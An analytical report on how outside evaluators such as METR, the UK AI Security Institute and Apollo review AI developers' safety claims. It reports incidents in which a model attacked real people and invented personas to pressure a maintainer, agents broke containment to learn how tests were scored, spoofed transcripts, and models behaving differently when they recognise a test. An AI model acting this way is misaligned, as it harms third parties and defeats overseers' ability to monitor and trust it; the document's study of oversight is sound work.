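METR made its sharpest criticism in May 2026, when it reviewed a different part of Anthropic's February Risk Report, on whether a model could automate research and development well enough to bring about a catastrophe. Although this question concerns what a model can do rather than what it tends to do, it involves the same kind of self-judgment as a question about misalignment, because the company interprets ambiguous evidence about its own model and benefits from a reassuring answer.

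Anthropic had concluded that the risk was very low, partly from a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence either way. The sample was small, the questions were coarse and poorly framed, and METR had found in earlier research that people answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", a mistake that favoured the company but could easily have been an accident. METR's broader objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before it could do all of the work.

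METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for reasons Anthropic had not given. By May, METR had run its own tests, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any important field. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. As far as anyone can tell, Anthropic's conclusion was right, but its published argument was too weak to support it.

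The October 2026 review of the misalignment section in Anthropic's August Risk Report had the narrowest basis. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. They made minor changes after Anthropic commented on a draft, but kept all their conclusions. Reviewers who see only a company's report can find gaps in its argument but have no way to discover a transcript the company left out. Specialist committees in drug trials have a similar limitation, because they can judge only the cases that local staff send them.

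In November, METR returned to automated research, this time with much better access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

This review also revealed a difference between Anthropic's private and public reports. The public report that August said AI's boost to Anthropic's research was significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but Anthropic also wrote that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures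 that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

Anthropic's public wording was consistent with its best estimate, and a company that thinks its estimate is too high has some reason to describe it as below two. But the wording left out the doubt about that estimate, which readers needed to judge how close Anthropic was to its threshold. Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, but it is unclear whether the review influenced the decision.

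### Mythos 5 in the British tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found its own evidence of misalignment in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into a real software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer. A human reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

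The institute had its own conflict of interest. While Anthropic stood to benefit if the exercise was blamed, blaming the model would have suited the institute, whose staff had deliberately given the models internet access and had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran. In some runs, a faulty instruction also led the model to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules.

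Both were fairly hard on themselves. The institute published its mistakes and said it had been too slow to reconsider internet access as models improved. It also pointed out that the faulty instruction couldn't explain everything, because the model sometimes behaved the same way when it had what it needed to solve the task properly. Anthropic had said in September that it would assess these transcripts too. In October it published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, which called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

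In August the institute was unsure whether Mythos 5 thought the people it was targeting were fictional. Its October investigation, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, tested this by replaying the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. The harmless explanation, that the model believed its targets weren't real, is therefore weaker here than for Anthropic's own break-ins, where telling Mythos 5 that a system was live on the internet always made it abandon its original route.

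Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The institute's result could mean that they are better behaved, or only that they are better at recognising this kind of test. Anthropic would prefer the first explanation.

The agreement between Anthropic and the institute is more informative than most of METR's agreements with Anthropic. The institute ran the tests, held the transcripts and published first, so Anthropic could not choose which evidence the institute saw. But by October a more lenient verdict would have been hard for Anthropic to defend, because the institute's account had been public since August and Anthropic had already withdrawn its first, more lenient reading of its own incidents.

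### The attack on Hugging Face

In the last week of August 2026, OpenAI published its technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face. The same week, two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an analysis of the agents' behaviour, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). The two accounts address partly different questions. OpenAI's report explains how the attack happened, while METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concentrates on what the agents were trying to do and how they worked together.

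noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* summarises the main findings. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of them took part in the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents wanted to find out how their test was scored. The usual account, in which they were after the answers, makes the attack look like simple cheating. Either aim would count as misalignment, but a developer that knows only how the agents got out would fix its security and might leave the training that produced the behaviour as it was.

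The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), they could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. According to noze, about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined had been spoofed. An outsider who relies on transcripts can therefore be misled by the models as well as by the company.

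The lack of access to the model matters most for judging misalignment. Anthropic overturned its July reading largely by rerunning Mythos 5 with altered evidence, which nobody can do from a transcript. According to The Decoder, METR now argues that investigators should be able to run every model involved in an incident, read the complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For the most thorough investigations, it would also like developers to test whether removing parts of the training data changes the behaviour.

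### Rivals testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own alignment tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. Each published its results that August. A rival has the opposite interest from the developer, because it gains customers if the developer's model looks bad.

Anthropic and OpenAI judged each other's models less harshly than their rivalry would suggest. Anthropic's *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025) reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was aligned at least as well as Anthropic's own models overall. It was more critical of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which cooperated more readily with harmful requests. Apart from o3, every model flattered users to some degree, including Anthropic's. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one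 test of factual accuracy, which reduced their errors but made them less useful.

Rivalry may have had little effect because each company was evaluating the other. A company that exaggerated its rival's faults could expect the same treatment in return, and both wanted to look like responsible developers. This could also have made them too gentle with each other. A test in which only one company published its findings would show more clearly how a rival's interest affects its reading of the evidence.

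The exercise was still useful because different companies look for different problems. For example, OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025, whereas Anthropic's tests included one. But both companies tested models that were already on sale. A rival could have prevented a bad release only by testing the model beforehand, and few developers would give an unreleased model to a competitor.

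### The verdicts side by side

METR doesn't accept cash from AI developers, but it does accept free use of their models, as METR acknowledges.

| Case and date of outside verdict | Developer's verdict | Outsider's verdict | Outsider's access | Payment from developer | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | Very low but not negligible | METR agreed, but disputed parts of the argument | Full drafts and other internal material | No cash | METR saw the passages Anthropic cut from its own report |
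| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Very low but not negligible | METR agreed, but doubted the tests' sensitivity | Full report and other internal material | No cash | METR published reviews of both versions |
| Automated research, May 2026 | Very low | METR agreed, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate | Some internal material | No cash | METR published reviews of both versions |
| Automated research, November 2026 | Low | METR agreed, but thought a warning threshold had plausibly been crossed | Private report, internal data and interviews | No cash, free use of models | Anthropic could redact, and METR could disclose that it had |
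| Hugging Face attack, August 2026 | Explained how the agents broke in | METR and Redwood explained the agents' reasoning and cooperation | Six days on site, without the model | None | OpenAI could redact |
| Mythos 5 in British tests, October 2026 | "A severe form of dishonesty" | AISI found that attacks continued when the model knew its target was real | AISI's own tests and transcripts | Government body | AISI published its own account |
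| Anthropic and OpenAI testing each other, August 2025 | Models already on sale | Mixed results for both companies | Public models with fewer safeguards | None | Each published its own findings |

In all four of its reviews in the table, METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of catastrophic risk. Its disagreements were about how well the evidence supported that level and, in November, whether Anthropic had reached a threshold on the way to greater danger. Four reviews of one company by one organisation are a small sample, and several reuse the same kinds of evidence.

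Agreement on the conclusion may have been easy so far. If a model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, people will conclude that the risk is low whether they reason carefully or carelessly. Their agreement therefore gives no assurance about a more capable model. METR's objections to the survey and the alignment tests would matter a great deal for such a model, because Anthropic might be relying on the same methods when the risk was no longer low.

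METR's main criticisms all suggest that Anthropic was too easily reassured. That pattern is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because reviewers checking an argument for safety naturally look for overconfidence and would seldom criticise a developer for worrying too much. In a fairer test, reviewers would also check some alarming findings, without being told which answer the developer preferred.

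### How much agreement is worth

An outsider's agreement is stronger evidence when the outsider would have noticed a mistake. Suppose that one in ten of a developer's reassuring verdicts is wrong, and that reviewers endorse 95% of the correct ones. If reviewers who can read the transcripts also endorse 20% of the wrong verdicts, their agreement lowers the chance of a mistake from 10% to about 2%. If reviewers who see only the developer's summary endorse 70% of the wrong ones, their agreement lowers it only to about 8%. These figures are invented, but they show why a review of the developer's own summary should reassure people much less than an investigation of the underlying evidence.

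The developer's choice of reviewer weakens the evidence further. A company can invite back the reviewers whose methods and assumptions resemble its own, even if every reviewer is honest. Reviewers know that their access can depend on the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's statement that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

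In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not independent enough to hold Anthropic to account. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. It also uses models for free, which has real value. Gyges points out that METR received $10 million from a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a charitable funder whose main backers have invested in Anthropic. METR has about 35 employees, which makes it tiny compared with Anthropic, and Anthropic could end its access at any time.

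The grant is less damaging than it sounds. It reaches METR through two other organisations, which gives Anthropic little control over what METR writes, and METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic in public. But Gyges is right that METR lacks the powers of a bank supervisor, whom a bank can't remove, although Anthropic's chief executive has compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. The effect of personal closeness is harder to judge, because Moore's experiments tested only a few minutes of conversation.

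A veto or a right to redact can affect what a review says even when the company never uses it. Anthropic made no redactions to the October review, but the reviewers wrote it knowing that Anthropic could block publication. Readers also see only the reviews that are published. If a developer blocked one review in five and nobody could mention it, the public would see four favorable reviews and think that every review had been favorable.

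### What Anthropic removed in November

METR's best-informed assessment of Anthropic is also one of the hardest for outsiders to check. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny reports that they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear instructions, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

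METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and now its Responsible Scaling Officer, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster, Brinsa reports.

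This is a serious reason, because a detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research would be valuable to competitors, and helping them go faster could increase the danger the assessment was meant to measure. But withholding that account also protects Anthropic's profits, and McCandlish is one of the two people who approve the company's judgments of risk. Outsiders can't tell whether he would have cut as much from a report about another company.

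METR writes that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way, and that its own staff and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. This ambiguity makes the redactions a bigger loss for readers, who have to trust METR's interpretation of the hidden evidence as well as its accuracy in reporting it. They would lose little if the redactions hid a clear measurement that METR only had to report accurately.

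Without the hidden material, a reader of the published test scores can't tell whether the rate of progress has barely changed or nearly tripled. METR's main analysis of the scores gives a rate 1.9 times the earlier one, but other reasonable ways of analyzing them give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

Anthropic also influenced what METR examined. Partway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR hadn't reached any conclusion on this, so Anthropic was not suppressing a finding, but the public still doesn't know how the computing power was divided. In both cases, METR's main protection was that it could disclose that evidence was missing and describe in general terms what kind.

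A second outside organisation could read the full version, write down its own interpretation before seeing METR's, and publish only whether the two agreed. Anthropic's rivals would learn nothing new, and readers would no longer depend on one organisation's judgment. The second organisation would have to be one that Anthropic had not picked, such as a government institute.

### Embedded assessments

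In an embedded assessment, outside assessors get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. The first was in March 2026, when one METR staff member spent three weeks testing part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that the staff member found several weaknesses Anthropic hadn't known about. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood also found weaknesses during a three-week exercise at OpenAI. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but METR hadn't verified this.

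Around the same time as the first pilot, METR assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at once in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Using one assessor for several companies makes their results easier to compare, and makes it more obvious when one company refuses to share something the others have shared.

In September 2026, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei promised to give a team of outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, whether or not other companies did the same. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman then made a similar promise. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had started. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices and that the company can't veto what they publish. EconoTimes'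 *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive information.

Anthropic has also engaged Accenture, a consulting firm. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the evaluations, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and a finding that kept a popular model off the market could hurt that work. Andersen had a similar conflict of interest when it both audited Enron and sold it consulting services.

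On November 16, OpenAI signed its first agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study or test AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but thinks the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which a model learns by being rewarded for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run and test versions of the model saved during training.

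A six-person team from Apollo Research has four months to check four of OpenAI's claims about its models. OpenAI claims that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that the models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends building assessments around claims like these. Making them commits the developer to statements that can turn out to be false, much as registering a trial's main outcome in advance commits a drug company. But assessors who only check the developer's claims may miss problems those claims don't cover.

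OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It may also disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction guards against repeating a misunderstanding or a rumour, but it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence from the people most likely to know about a problem. OpenAI's staff also had reason to be cautious, because five weeks earlier the company had dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute that involved their contacts with METR.

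Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's. Its researchers will study the models' internal computation, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is good evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but Goodfire also has an unusual reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, which is both its client and a potential buyer.

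Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at GovAI, recommend stronger terms:

- **Access.** Assessors should see what employees doing similar risk assessments, or senior alignment researchers, can see. The developer should grant further requests unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and should tell the assessors what that reason is.
- **Timing.** Assessments should run continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes.
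- **Publication.** Assessors should publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could redact narrowly defined sensitive information, but the assessors would keep editorial control and say when a redaction mattered to their conclusions.
- **Response.** A named senior employee should be accountable for dealing with the findings, and the developer should publish which recommendations it will adopt.
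- **Escalation.** Serious or unresolved concerns should go to the board or another oversight body. As assessments mature, they should go to a government body if the company's own oversight has failed.

These terms would have helped in several of the cases above. Continuous access might have let METR criticise Anthropic's staff survey before the company relied on it. A quarterly report would arrive sooner than METR's November review, which came out almost four months after the date it assessed. The recommendation on escalation matters most for ambiguous findings, because disagreements about what a transcript means would go to people other than the executives who want to release the model.

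Better access will also bring assessors closer to the people they assess. One member of METR's autumn team had been discussing a job at Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Such conflicts will probably be common, since the companies can pay far more than a nonprofit and want the skills assessors have. Charnock and colleagues mention a waiting period before an assessor may change jobs, mainly to protect company secrets, but it would also make a future job offer less tempting.

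Even if a developer never offers them jobs, assessors who spend months among its staff will hear the staff's explanation of almost every worrying result. Before hearing any explanations, the assessors could read a random sample of transcripts and record what they think each one shows. The staff could then explain the context, and the assessors would publish how many of their readings changed and in which direction.
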